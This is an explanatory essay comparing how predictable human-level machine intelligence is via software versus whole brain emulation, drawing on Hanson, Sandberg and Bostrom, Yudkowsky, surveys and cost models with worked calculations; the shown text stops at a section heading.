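# Predicting human-level machine intelligence: software compared with brain emulation

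## The two routes and what there is to predict

Human-level machine intelligence means machines that do nearly all mental work as well as people do. There are two broad ways to build it. On the software route, engineers write or train programs to match human ability without copying a particular brain. In whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, engineers scan a working brain in great detail and build a computer model that behaves as the original would. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who used to write AI software for a living, calls a working emulation of a human mind an *em*.

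People have tried for decades to predict when either route will succeed and what the world will look like afterwards. Their forecasts are hard to compare, partly because they are about different things and partly because "predictable" has several meanings.

### Copying a brain

Programmers face a small version of this choice when they want to run an old program on a new machine. They can study the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that works the same way. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and move the program across without understanding it. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his book of the same name, Hanson describes an em as a human mind moved across in the second way.

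To emulate a particular brain, engineers need a scan detailed enough to show the type, location and connections of each cell. They also need a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out, and computers cheap, fast and parallel enough to run all the cell models together. If they give each cell in the scan the model for its type and connect the models as the scan shows, the whole should turn inputs into outputs as the brain did. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that good enough models of small brain units ought to exist, because ordinary physics is local and finite and brain states are stable against small disturbances, though he added that such models might be hard to find.

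An emulation has to be right on the inside as well as in its behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, give a formal version of this. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output, with

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own rules F and G, *simulates* the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first only if F is also the same rule as f, up to a relabelling of states. Read strictly, the definition excludes any chaotic system, because small differences at the start grow until the two runs diverge. The brain is probably chaotic in places, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard that requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

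A chatbot trained on human writing belongs to the software route, however lifelike it is. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, imagine a language model trained on one person's diary. It might reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly but make up an answer when asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. A true emulation would find the memory, or report that there was none.

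Researchers disagree about how much anyone must know about the brain beforehand. Hanson told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that it is enough to know how each cell type processes signals, without knowing why the arrangement works at higher levels. Sandberg and Bostrom come close to this view, but they think researchers will need some grasp of function to recognise which data matter and to test the result. Zanichelli and colleagues go further. Their own list of three capabilities consists of recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and emulation and embodiment, the last of which means connecting the model to a real or simulated body. The new item is recording live activity. A wiring diagram does not show how strongly or how often cells fire, and researchers can also check the finished model against the recordings.

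Neuroscientists seem to share part of this worry. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 of them how likely it is that an emulation reproducing an animal's long-term memory behaviour could in theory be made from a preserved brain. The median answer was 40% if activity recordings came only from other members of the species, and 62% if they came from the same individual. If recordings from the same individual turn out to be necessary, Hanson's cell models would require measurements taken from the brain being emulated while it was still alive.

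### Building one from programs

The software route covers any written or trained program that reaches human ability without copying a particular brain. Designs that borrow ideas from neuroscience still count as software.

In a May 2015 research proposal, filed with George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, Hanson distinguished two versions of the software route. In the first, people keep adding to and improving the stock of software tools at a fairly steady rate, much as they have since the first computers. The second is a more dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds, in which somebody discovers a grand theory that makes everything after it much easier. Hanson has said that he is sceptical of the grand theory.

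If human-level software will be the sum of many small additions, forecasters can use the rate of past additions as evidence about future progress. That rate may be of very little use if human-level software depends on a single discovery. Large neural networks do not fit either description cleanly, because they rely on one general training method but have improved over many releases.

### Three things to predict

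Even if both routes eventually work, there are three separate things to predict. The *arrival date* is the year in which a route first yields human-level machine intelligence. The *character* of the resulting minds includes their abilities, motives, design and number. The *transition* is the period in which machines go from doing little of the world's mental work to doing most of it.

Knowing one of these need not help much with predicting another. It is hard to predict, even to within a decade, when electric cars will make up most of the cars on the world's roads, but the change will be gradual because cars last for years and owners replace them one at a time. The end of analogue television in the United States was abrupt, but people knew the date months ahead because Congress had set 12 June 2009 as the last day for analogue broadcasts from full-power stations. On that day, an old set with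 an aerial and no converter box lost nearly all its channels.

Arrival and transition can also be far apart on a single route. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) has a companion question about cost. Forty-one people had estimated that running the first human emulation would cost about $7,620 for each hour it experiences, with a range from $138 to $381,000. At $7,620 an hour, the emulation would be a scientific triumph but would displace almost nobody, so the transition would still lie ahead, whereas at $138 it would already be cheaper than some lawyers.

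Hanson has long treated the world after the transition as easier to predict than the transition itself. In 1994 he compared a society of uploads, then the usual word for ems, to something on the horizon that is easier to see than the ground in between. In the later talk he distinguishes between projecting present trends, guessing when a disruptive technology will appear, and asking how such a technology would change everything else. He takes up the last task for ems, describing a settled society of them and setting aside the transition as harder to predict.

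### What "more reliably" can mean

A forecast may be better because it is narrower. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists, whose median estimates were a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075, 50% by 2125 and 90% by 2200. The first and last of those dates are 125 years apart, and a forecast that narrowed the range to 20 years would be much more useful to planners, if the evidence justified it.

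Or a forecast may be better calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. This is different from giving a narrow forecast. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a weatherman who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Calibration is also hard to check here, because that takes many settled forecasts and the first human-level machine will arrive only once. The best available substitute is to check the same people's forecasts of nearer events. The neuroscientists in the survey put even odds on an emulated roundworm by 2045 and an emulated mouse by 2065, so their record will build up slowly.

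The remaining sense in which emulation might be more predictable is that it would give earlier warning. *Whole brain emulation*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes emulation as more predictable than other forms of AI because somebody will very likely emulate a simple animal, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, before anybody emulates a person, which would give society some time to prepare. This is a real advantage, and one can accept it without having a date in mind. Its size depends on the gap between worm and human, which nobody knows, though the survey medians put it at eighty years. The argument covers only warning before human emulation arrives, so someone could accept it and still think that the transition afterwards would be very hard to foresee.

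A narrow range of dates is easy to mistake for a reliable forecast. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) estimated when emulation would become feasible. The model drew a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculated the resulting date, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of dates, which was the forecast. It gave a 50% probability to dates between 2047 and 2074. Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, praised the paper but objected to its assumption that the cost of computing would approach a floor by about 2040 and never fall below it. If computers keep getting cheaper, brain models that would be too expensive to run at the floor could become affordable later, and the forecast dates would shift.

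Whether or not Hanson is right about computing costs, those 27 years only measure how far the random draws disagreed with one another, given the floor. They include no allowance for the floor being a mistake. A forecaster can make the allowance explicitly. Say she thinks there is a 60% chance that the model's main assumptions hold, and that if they fail, the chance of a date between 2047 and 2074 is 20%. Her probability for that range is then

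0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38,

and she would have to widen the range to get back to 50%. The wider interval looks worse on the page but is the more reliable of the two. (The 60% and 20% are only for illustration.)

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Sandberg's dates have a further qualification. They hold only if emulation ever arrives, and Sandberg allows that it may not be feasible even in theory. This makes them a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated assumption is true. To turn it into a plain forecast one multiplies:

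P(emulation by 2059) = P(emulation ever) × P(emulation by 2059, given that it ever comes).

Sandberg put the last term at 50%. Someone who is 80% sure that emulation will come eventually should therefore give it a 40% chance of arriving by 2059, and someone who is 40% sure should give it 20%. For the second person, there is no year by which emulation is more likely than not.

The "if" can include important assumptions. Sandberg and Bostrom single out scale separation, the assumption that below some level of detail, individual workings don't matter and a summary of their effects is enough. Computers have this property, since one can emulate a chip by tracking its bits and ignoring the electric currents underneath. Turbulent fluids lack it. If brains are like turbulence in this respect, then emulation as they define it is infeasible, and the predicted dates are for something that cannot happen.

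Surveys of neuroscientists handle the condition differently. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues let people answer "Never", so their median of 2125 already includes the doubt and is not directly comparable with Sandberg's 2059. Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, asked 2,657 neuroscientists whether their field will achieve "mental uploading", the transfer of a person's mental activity to a synthetic device. Only 21.85% agreed. Navarro-Peña and colleagues contrast this with the 62% from the earlier survey and conclude that their own respondents are more conservative. They may be, but the comparison does not establish it, because the 62% is a median probability that assumes a complete structural map and recordings from the same animal, while the 21.85% is the share of people who agreed with an unconditional statement. A neuroscientist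 who thought uploading 40% likely would presumably not have agreed. It seems safe to say that there is plenty of doubt in the field, but neither survey settles how much, because few of the people invited answered (between 7% and 12% of those reached in the earlier one, under 2% in the later).

Other forecasts depend on which route succeeds first. Hanson's 1994 essay is about what follows if uploads come before human-level AI, and much of it would need rewriting if they came second. The 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016) gave uploads a 1% chance of coming first, though this doesn't make Hanson's analysis unsound.

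The question is whether forecasters can predict human-level machine intelligence more reliably if it comes as software than if it comes from a scanned brain, and whether the answer differs between the arrival date, the character of the minds and the transition. Hanson made the best-known argument about the transition. In the George Mason University proposal, he considered only the accumulation version of the software route, in a world where no single actor dominates, and claimed that this transition should be easier to forecast than the transition to a world of ems.

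## Why the value of unfinished systems matters for forecasting

Hanson argues for this claim in only a few sentences of the George Mason University proposal. He wrote the proposal for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, but Open Philanthropy funded the work. Its *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) records a grant of $277,435 over three years, including a small addition from 2017. The steps of Hanson's argument are as follows.

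1. Software that falls short of human ability still sells.
2. A partial or nearly finished emulation is worth far less.
3. If people can buy useful versions of a technology early, they adopt it gradually.
4. Forecasters can predict gradual adoption better than sudden adoption.
5. So the transition should be easier to forecast on the software route than on the emulation route.

Hanson explicitly states the two premises about value and the conclusion. He expects the arrival of ems to be "especially jerky and disruptive" because partial emulations have little value. He never explains why early sales would help a forecaster. The premises about gradual adoption supply the most natural explanation, but they are the weaker part of the argument.

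A system's *intermediate value* is what it is worth to buyers before it reaches human level. Hanson uses it only to draw a conclusion about the transition. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still not know in which decade human-level software will arrive or what its motives will be. The conclusion is also only a comparison, so the software transition might be easier to forecast than the brain emulation transition and still be very hard to forecast.

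Hanson planned his research around this conclusion. He had set the transition aside in his work on brain emulations, but he meant to study it for software. He would collect models of how a program's cost and value depend on factors such as its range of tasks, the number of earlier attempts and how much its surroundings vary. Then he would describe nearly human-level AI in the same terms. *AI As Software Grant* starts from the assumption that software does not fundamentally change and that the software sector slowly grows until it takes over the economy. Hanson challenged anyone who expected AI to differ from the previous seventy years of software to explain how, in terms a software engineer or an economist would recognise. Open Philanthropy's main reservation about the grant was that its staff might later conclude that advanced AI had always been likely to be very different from other software.

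### Ten years of invented sales

A made-up example shows how the value of unfinished systems helps a forecaster. Suppose the quality of both technologies rises by 0.1 a year, where 1 is human level. Software earns a share of its human-level earnings equal to the square of its quality. An emulation earns nothing below a quality of 0.95 and its full value above that.

| Year | Quality of both | Software sales (% of final value) | Rise on the year before | Emulation sales (% of final value) |
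|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 36 | 11 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 49 | 13 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 64 | 15 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 81 | 17 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 100 | 19 | 100 |

At the end of year 5, someone following software has five figures, and each yearly rise is two points larger than the one before. She therefore expects a rise of 11 points next year, and forecasts made this way will be right every year until the end. Someone following emulation has only five zeros, which are consistent with an em arriving in year 6, in year 60 or never.

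The software forecaster's position is a little worse than the table suggests, because she sees sales in dollars, not as percentages of their eventual total. If software will eventually earn $50 trillion a year, she has so far seen annual sales of $0.5, $2, $4.5, $8 and $12.5 trillion. She can correctly predict $18 trillion for next year without knowing where sales will level off. To predict when machines will do nearly all mental work, she needs a separate estimate of that ceiling, perhaps based on the wages people now earn for such work. Sales therefore help her much more in predicting the course of the transition than in predicting when it will be complete.

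Squaring quality is also a generous assumption about early sales. If software earned the eighth power of its quality instead, sales would be 0.4% of their final value in year 5, 17% in year 8 and 43% in year 9, with the remaining 57% arriving in the last year. Software would still sell early, but so little that a forecaster could easily miss what was coming. Much of the disagreement about Hanson's argument is about which of these curves is closer to the truth.

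### What a partial emulation might be good for

Hanson values an em as a worker, by comparing its cost with human wages. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) estimated that an em would have little direct value while it cost more than any human wage, after adjusting for its speed. Once an em cost less than most wages, he thought, exclusive rights to it would be worth many trillions of dollars. In a 2011 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, Hanson compared an unfinished emulation to an alien broadcast, which is noise until somebody works out the code and can then understand all of it.

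People usually make a bad version of a thing before a good one, and Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, a short entry on a personal wiki, raises the obvious question of why emulation would be different. Bad emulations will surely come first, but someone has to want to buy them. Their value may fall less steeply than Hanson supposes as quality drops, because brains keep working through a good deal of damage, and many people go back to their jobs after a stroke. But a stroke damages one area and spares the rest, whereas a poor emulation would probably have small errors in every connection, and nobody knows how a mind would behave in that condition.

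Brain emulation also has uses that don't require emulating a whole person. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons suggests that researchers could run some experiments on a brain model before trying them in living subjects, which might save money in fields such as mental health. They could also use the model to test ideas about how the firing of neurons gives rise to personality. Engineers could study how a brain solves a computing problem and borrow the solution, as people have long borrowed drugs and materials from nature. A drug company might pay for a model mouse that predicts the effect of a sedative.

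These uses weaken Hanson's premise less than they seem to, because he claimed that partial emulations are worth far less than unfinished software, not that they are worthless. Laboratory tools are bought from research budgets, which are vastly smaller than the total wages working ems could compete for. Sales of these tools would also be poor evidence about the em transition. Revenue from a simulated mouse depends on what drug companies spend on mouse experiments, so it might grow for decades without human emulation coming any closer, or level off just before the first em appeared. If engineers copy an algorithm from a brain into a program, the program's sales count toward software rather than emulation.

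A model of a generic human brain would be a more serious exception. Schons expects the first models to pool data from many people without reproducing any particular person or their memories. Such a model would not be an emulation in Hanson's sense, but if it could learn a job, employers might pay for it years before anyone could copy an experienced lawyer.

Even if emulations either work or don't, they could still spread gradually, because the first working ones may be expensive to run. Developers would then sell to the best-paid professions first and to others as the cost fell, much as Hanson expects of software. How long this would take depends partly on which of the required technologies arrives last and on how fast developers find shortcuts that lower the running cost. Hanson expected them to find savings of several orders of magnitude easily at first. A thousandfold saving would bring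 the Metaculus estimate of $7,620 an hour down to $7.62, which is below the minimum wage in many countries. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could make such savings without understanding the emulated mind well enough to write an AI from scratch. If he is right, emulations would stay expensive for longer, and the transition would be slower and easier to follow.

### Selling early and spreading slowly

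Hanson later asked why some new technologies replace the old ones almost completely while others coexist with them for centuries. Asphalt carries most traffic, though gravel still covers a lot of road. Air-conditioning has largely displaced fans and thick walls in rich, hot places. Yet people still walk, build with wood and read on paper. In his view, the outcome depends on how large the new technology's average advantage is relative to how much that advantage varies across uses. He added that the technologies that almost completely replace old ones tend to arrive all at once, from one or a few key innovations.

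One can put rough numbers on this. Suppose that the advantage of machines over people varies across mental tasks in a bell curve, with mean *a* and standard deviation *s*, and that machines take every task in which their advantage is positive. Their share of tasks is then Φ(*a*/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Machines go from 10% of tasks to 90% as *a* climbs from −1.28*s* to +1.28*s*, so the number of years this takes is

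2.56 × *s* ÷ (yearly rise in *a*).

The change takes about 26 years if the average advantage rises by a tenth of a standard deviation each year, and about two and a half years if it rises by a full standard deviation each year.

Hanson regards ems as an all-or-nothing technology. An em is a close substitute for a human in almost any mental job, so its advantage varies little and it should displace nearly everybody over a short period. Mental tasks and the programs that do them vary much more, so he expects software to take over more slowly.

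But Hanson also gave a good reason to doubt this. Human brains run on the same slow biological hardware in every job, while computers have been getting faster for every kind of program at once. He allowed that this speedup might outweigh the variety among tasks, so that people would quickly lose to computers at almost all of them. In the formula, *s* is large, but *a* rises so fast that the size of *s* hardly matters. Early sales therefore make slow adoption more likely but don't guarantee it, because software could earn modest sums for decades from the tasks that suit it and then take most of the others within a few years.

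A "gradual" transition could still be fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later passage in which Hanson expects a transition of roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He thought either ems or some more alien kind of AI might cause this. Ten years is long enough to collect data and revise a forecast, though a government may find it short.

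Ems might also spread more slowly than the phrase "all-or-nothing" suggests. Air-conditioning took decades to become standard in American homes. In 2008 Hanson himself thought that ems would need months or years to get past regulators, and that firms would have to reorganise before using them. So forecasters would have something to watch on both routes, but on the emulation route they would start much later, when the first ems went on sale.

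### One insight or many small ones

A single big discovery would soon make the products on sale obsolete, so their early sales would be unreliable evidence for forecasts. The record of past additions to software would be unreliable too. The likelihood of such a discovery depends on *lumpiness*, the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued about lumpiness since 2008.

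In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that building a mind would take "about ten more insights", definitely more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. But he thought that one or two insights into architecture, meaning the overall design of a mind, could put one project so far ahead that it would dominate all the others.

Yudkowsky's evidence came mostly from biology. He pointed out that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, and only about thirty thousand genes for the whole body, so the design of the brain cannot be very long. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, and the two lines separated only about five million years ago, yet chimpanzees do no science and take almost no part in the economy. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed that one improvement had led to another in our ancestors. For example, getting better at modelling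 other minds may also have helped them model their own. He expected something similar in machines. A reader commenting on *Hard Takeoff* quotes his prediction of a discontinuity "at the point where the AI understands how to do AI theory".

Yudkowsky also said in the debate that dialing 90% of his phone number correctly does not get you 90% of him. Hanson had just made a similar argument about emulations, but Yudkowsky applied it to minds in general, including ones that engineers write from scratch. If he is right, the value of software follows a much steeper curve than the square in the invented example, and Hanson's contrast between software and emulation mostly disappears.

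Hanson replied that minds are powerful mainly because of their content, the huge stock of knowledge, routines and strategies they hold. He compared them to New York. Someone could build a city in the desert with better streets and subways, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes from all the people already in it doing particular things. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), he added that the brain seems to consist of many different modules, and that a single task may use several of them. The more modules there are, the less a better version of any one will improve the whole. If a system's output depends equally on fifty modules, doubling the output of one raises the total by 2%. Without a specific reason to expect AI to be different, he would use the size of past software advances as the guide.

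Open Philanthropy's staff suggested an intermediate possibility, in which a few insights might produce a system that quickly learns how to improve itself in many areas. The finished mind could then be as complex as Hanson thinks, but the complexity would come from the system's own learning.

Large neural networks probably come closest to this description, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Hanson said in 2011 that machines would somehow have to inherit what is in our heads, and Yudkowsky said that a well-designed AI would absorb it from the internet. Each was partly right. On lumpiness, Hanson looks closer to right so far, because the networks have improved over many releases.

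A decade after their first exchange, Hanson looked for evidence in citations. A study in *Science* had found that most fields have the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If bigger advances attract more citations, this suggests that most fields are about equally lumpy. Hanson predicted that recent machine learning would fit the pattern too and proposed a test of this, but he did not run it. He also noted that his opponents could argue that citations might depend only on how an advance ranks within its field, in which case the curves would match however unequal the advances were. Citations also miss research that companies keep secret, and companies do a good deal of AI research.

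Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go without using human games and soon surpassed earlier programs that had used them. Hanson answered that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, although two big jumps in a row would be stronger evidence. Suppose a jump of this size has a 10% chance of occurring in a given period if AI progress is ordinary, and a 30% chance if it is unusually lumpy. Someone who initially gave the lumpy view a 10% probability should raise it to 25% after one jump and to 50% after two. On these numbers, a single jump matters more than Hanson allowed, but his view is still more likely after it.

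A reader of the same post made what may be the best objection. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and none of them alone produced any explosion. Together, they took the yield from nothing to 22 kilotons. Small innovations can add up to a sudden result. Hanson already believes this about emulation, which needs steady progress in scanning, modelling and computing before anything works. Evidence that AI research advances in small steps therefore does not rule out a sudden jump in its value.

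The value of software will also grow smoothly only if customers can use it for some tasks before it can do the rest. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on Hanson's blog, distinguishes the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks, the latter of which the engineer Eric Drexler had written about. Programs can take over mental work one service at a time if it divides into many separate services, but not if most jobs need a single mind that can do everything.

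Rob Bensinger raised a more general objection in a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Whether some reachable algorithm does science as well as people without a great deal of computing power is a fact about the physical world, and he did not see how the small size of most past innovations could settle it. It can't, but past innovations are a sensible starting point for a forecaster who doesn't know whether the algorithm exists. They make smooth progress in software more likely than a sudden jump, but leave a real chance of a jump.

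### Milestones without revenue

The emulation forecaster in the invented example saw only zeros because she looked only at sales. If she had been able to measure quality, she would have seen it rise by 0.1 a year, and if she had also known the threshold, she could have predicted the jump in year 10. If she had known only that the threshold was between 0.65 and 0.95, she could have predicted only that the jump would come between years 7 and 10.

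Researchers can measure something like quality by testing emulations of simpler animals. Schons expects them to start with brains of fewer than a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies or larval zebrafish, and then move on to mice and people. An emulated mouse would be a clear warning even if it made no money.

But if the surveyed neuroscientists' median dates are right, forecasters would get only two such warnings in the century before the first human brain emulation, from emulations of a worm and a mouse. Software companies, by contrast, report new revenue figures several times a year.

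Still, milestones reveal a gap in Hanson's argument. A sudden change can be easy to forecast if people know when it is coming, as American television viewers did before the 2009 switch to digital broadcasting. Hanson's conclusion that the em transition is especially hard to forecast also requires that nobody will know its date well in advance. He may be right, but that depends on how well people can predict when emulation will arrive, which the low value of partial emulations does not determine.

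Sales can also mislead forecasters because companies reinvest them to speed up progress. If reinvestment in the invented example adds 0.3 times the previous year's sales, as a share of final value, to each year's gain in quality, software reaches human level in year 7 instead of year 10. Sales in the first three years would be 1%, 4.1% and 9.9% of the final value, close to the 1%, 4% and 9% in the table. A forecaster in year 3 would therefore be unlikely to notice that her forecast was three years too late.

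Investment in brain emulation could rise suddenly. Hanson doubted in 2008 that any investor would pay a trillion dollars for a 1% chance of producing an em, but he thought dozens of groups would try once the price fell below a billion, and that most would fail within a decade. Once one succeeded, even with a very expensive em, much more investment would follow, and the leader would probably be no more than a year ahead. In such a race, the earlier pace of brain scanning would be a poor guide to its later pace.

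In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that he expects concrete signs of problems with AI to appear before it is too late to deal with them. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris he worried that if Hanson is wrong about gradual progress, people might not find out until the disaster had happened. That possibility is a reason to prepare for a sudden transition, even for people who think a gradual one is more likely.

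### Who is paying

Nobody now disputes that unfinished AI software sells, but the size of the sales is less certain. The firmest figure for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, comes from its chief financial officer, who reported over $20 billion in annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). Later reports put the figure above $40 billion (The Business Times, August 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*) and then, citing unnamed sources, at nearly $70 billion (Axios, September 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters relied on a single source for its figure of over $65 billion for OpenAI's rival Anthropic (August 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

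The August and September reports on OpenAI are less than seven weeks apart. Either its revenue grew by well over half in that time or, perhaps more likely, the reports counted different things. A forecaster who relies on sales has to work with figures that are this hard to interpret. Even the highest figures, added together, come to roughly 0.1 per cent of world output, so most of the growth such a forecaster would track has yet to happen.

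Capital spending is much larger. After the first quarter of 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend a combined $725 billion that year, up 77% (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*). Amazon has since raised its share to $220 billion (Fortune, July 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). These are plans, and they cover some things besides AI. They also depend on what companies expect AI to earn later, so a change of mind among investors could slow progress while sales were still rising.

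Emulation has nothing comparable. According to Schons, only a few hundred researchers worldwide work on it. Public funders include the US National Institutes of Health, which in 2023 began a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. E11 Bio, a non-profit, is developing ways to label neurons so that software can trace them more easily. Google Research has built its own tracing tool and works with Harvard and the Janelia research centre on a combined record of activity and wiring in a single larval zebrafish. That kind of dataset has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Hanson had no dedicated funding for his book on what ems would do to society.

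Schons thinks about $100 million would pay for a serious attempt to emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons. At their planned rate, the four technology companies spend that much in a little over an hour. He estimates that the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain would cost about $1 billion and the first of a human brain tens of billions, with large margins of error on both. Even the human emulation would cost only as much as the companies spend in a few weeks.

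The money exists, but investors have chosen to put it elsewhere. Hanson's premise that partial emulations are worth little would explain this choice because, as he noted in 2008, few investors today will accept a decade of losses. But investors would also stay away if they thought emulation was impossible or a century off, so the funding gap is only weak evidence for his premise. The gap does make emulation harder to forecast, since a single rich backer could change the pace of the whole field.

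## Dating brain emulation from its component technologies

Hanson's claim is about the transition. Sandberg and Bostrom made the better-known argument about the arrival date in their 2008 roadmap, which is that emulation's is easier to predict. Emulation has a well-defined goal, so engineers can list what it requires and measure how far present microscopes and computers fall short. They wrote that we have no "clear metric" of how far away success is for artificial intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also contrasts emulation's measurable milestones, such as scanning resolution and simulation speed, with AI's ambiguous benchmarks.

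Forecasters can use a list of required technologies to date brain emulation only if the list is complete and they can date every item on it; both conditions are harder to meet than they look.

### How much detail a brain model needs

Sandberg and Bostrom split the three basic requirements (a scan, a model and enough computing power) into twenty narrower capabilities, from preserving the tissue to simulating a body for the emulation to control. Most of these are harder to achieve when the model includes more detail, so the difficulty of emulation depends heavily on how much detail is enough.

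"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) uses a scale of eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain. A level 1 model tracks only high-level information processing, as classic AI programs did, and a level 11 model tracks quantum interactions between molecules. Finer models need far more computing power but less understanding, because scientists know the mechanics of molecules better than they know what a brain region computes. The table gives some of the paper's estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time, with the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it.

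| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year, ordinary computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of each cell and state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a cell | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
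| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

At level 5, the projected date differs by 35 years depending on whether one extrapolates from the price of ordinary computers or from the faster progress of supercomputers. A project with a $1 billion budget could bring the dates forward by about 19 years for ordinary computers and 11 years for supercomputers.

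There is very little evidence behind the choice of level. About a dozen invited experts, including Hanson, attended the workshop that led to the roadmap, and an informal poll there found a consensus for levels 4 to 6. Two participants hoped that coarser models would be enough, and two thought that level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first.

Some of the required technologies are also much easier to forecast than others. Computers improve because a mass market pays for them, and their prices have followed steady trends for decades. Progress in microscopes and image-processing software depends on research budgets and niche customers. Almost nobody outside emulation needs to handle huge numbers of tissue blocks or infer a cell's function from its image. Sandberg and Bostrom consider these capabilities the hardest to forecast because they attract few researchers and little funding.

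Bostrom returned to the comparison in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He was more confident that emulation was at least about fifteen years away than that AI was, because emulation needed several difficult precursor technologies that did not yet exist. He thought an ordinary personal computer could probably run a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself, so he could not rule out that somebody would soon have the insight needed to write one, though he considered it unlikely.

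The lack of a necessary technology is good evidence that brain emulation will not arrive soon. New microscopes have to be designed, built in quantity and run for years, and outsiders would notice. But a missing technology only helps set the earliest date at which emulation could arrive. In 1890, anyone could see that people would not reach the Moon within fifteen years, since no suitable rocket existed, and this gave no hint that they would get there in 1969.

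### One draw by hand

Sandberg's Monte Carlo model is an attempt to put dates on the other side as well. Each run of the model works as follows.

1. Draw a level of detail from a bell curve centred near level 5, with a spread of about one level, and look up the computing power it requires.
2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a future course for the price of computing, and find the year in which the budget buys enough.
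4. Draw a year within the next thirty in which serious research on scanning whole brains begins. Add a delay for scanning, from a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of ten years.
5. Add to the same starting year a separate delay for the neuroscience, with a standard deviation of thirty years.

Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three technologies does:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

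To model the price of computing, Sandberg resampled historical data and fitted an S-shaped curve to each sample, in which performance per dollar rises quickly and eventually levels off. He based the scanning delay on projects like the sequencing of the human genome, which scaled up a working method over about a decade. He admits the neuroscience delay was the hardest to estimate. He ran the model 100,000 times.

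A single run is easy to do by hand with the roadmap's simpler price trend. In 2007, a dollar of ordinary computing bought about 2.33 million operations per second, and the trend multiplies this by ten every 6.36 years. Suppose the draw gives level 5 and a budget of $100 million. The project then needs 10²² ÷ 10⁸ = 10¹⁴ operations per second for each dollar, so

T_hardware = 2007 + 6.36 × log₁₀(10¹⁴ ÷ 2.33 million) ≈ 2056.

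Suppose also that serious research begins in 2029, scanning takes 14 years, and the neuroscience takes 22. Scanning is ready in 2043 and the neuroscience in 2051, but the project has to wait for computers until 2056.

If only the level of detail changes, the computers for level 4 would be ready by 2030, and emulation would arrive in 2051, when the neuroscience is done. At level 6, the computers would not be ready until 2075, which would delay emulation until then. The workshop's consensus covered all three levels, from 4 to 6, so the dates it allows in this one run span 24 years.

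### A 27-year spread and a 51-year shift

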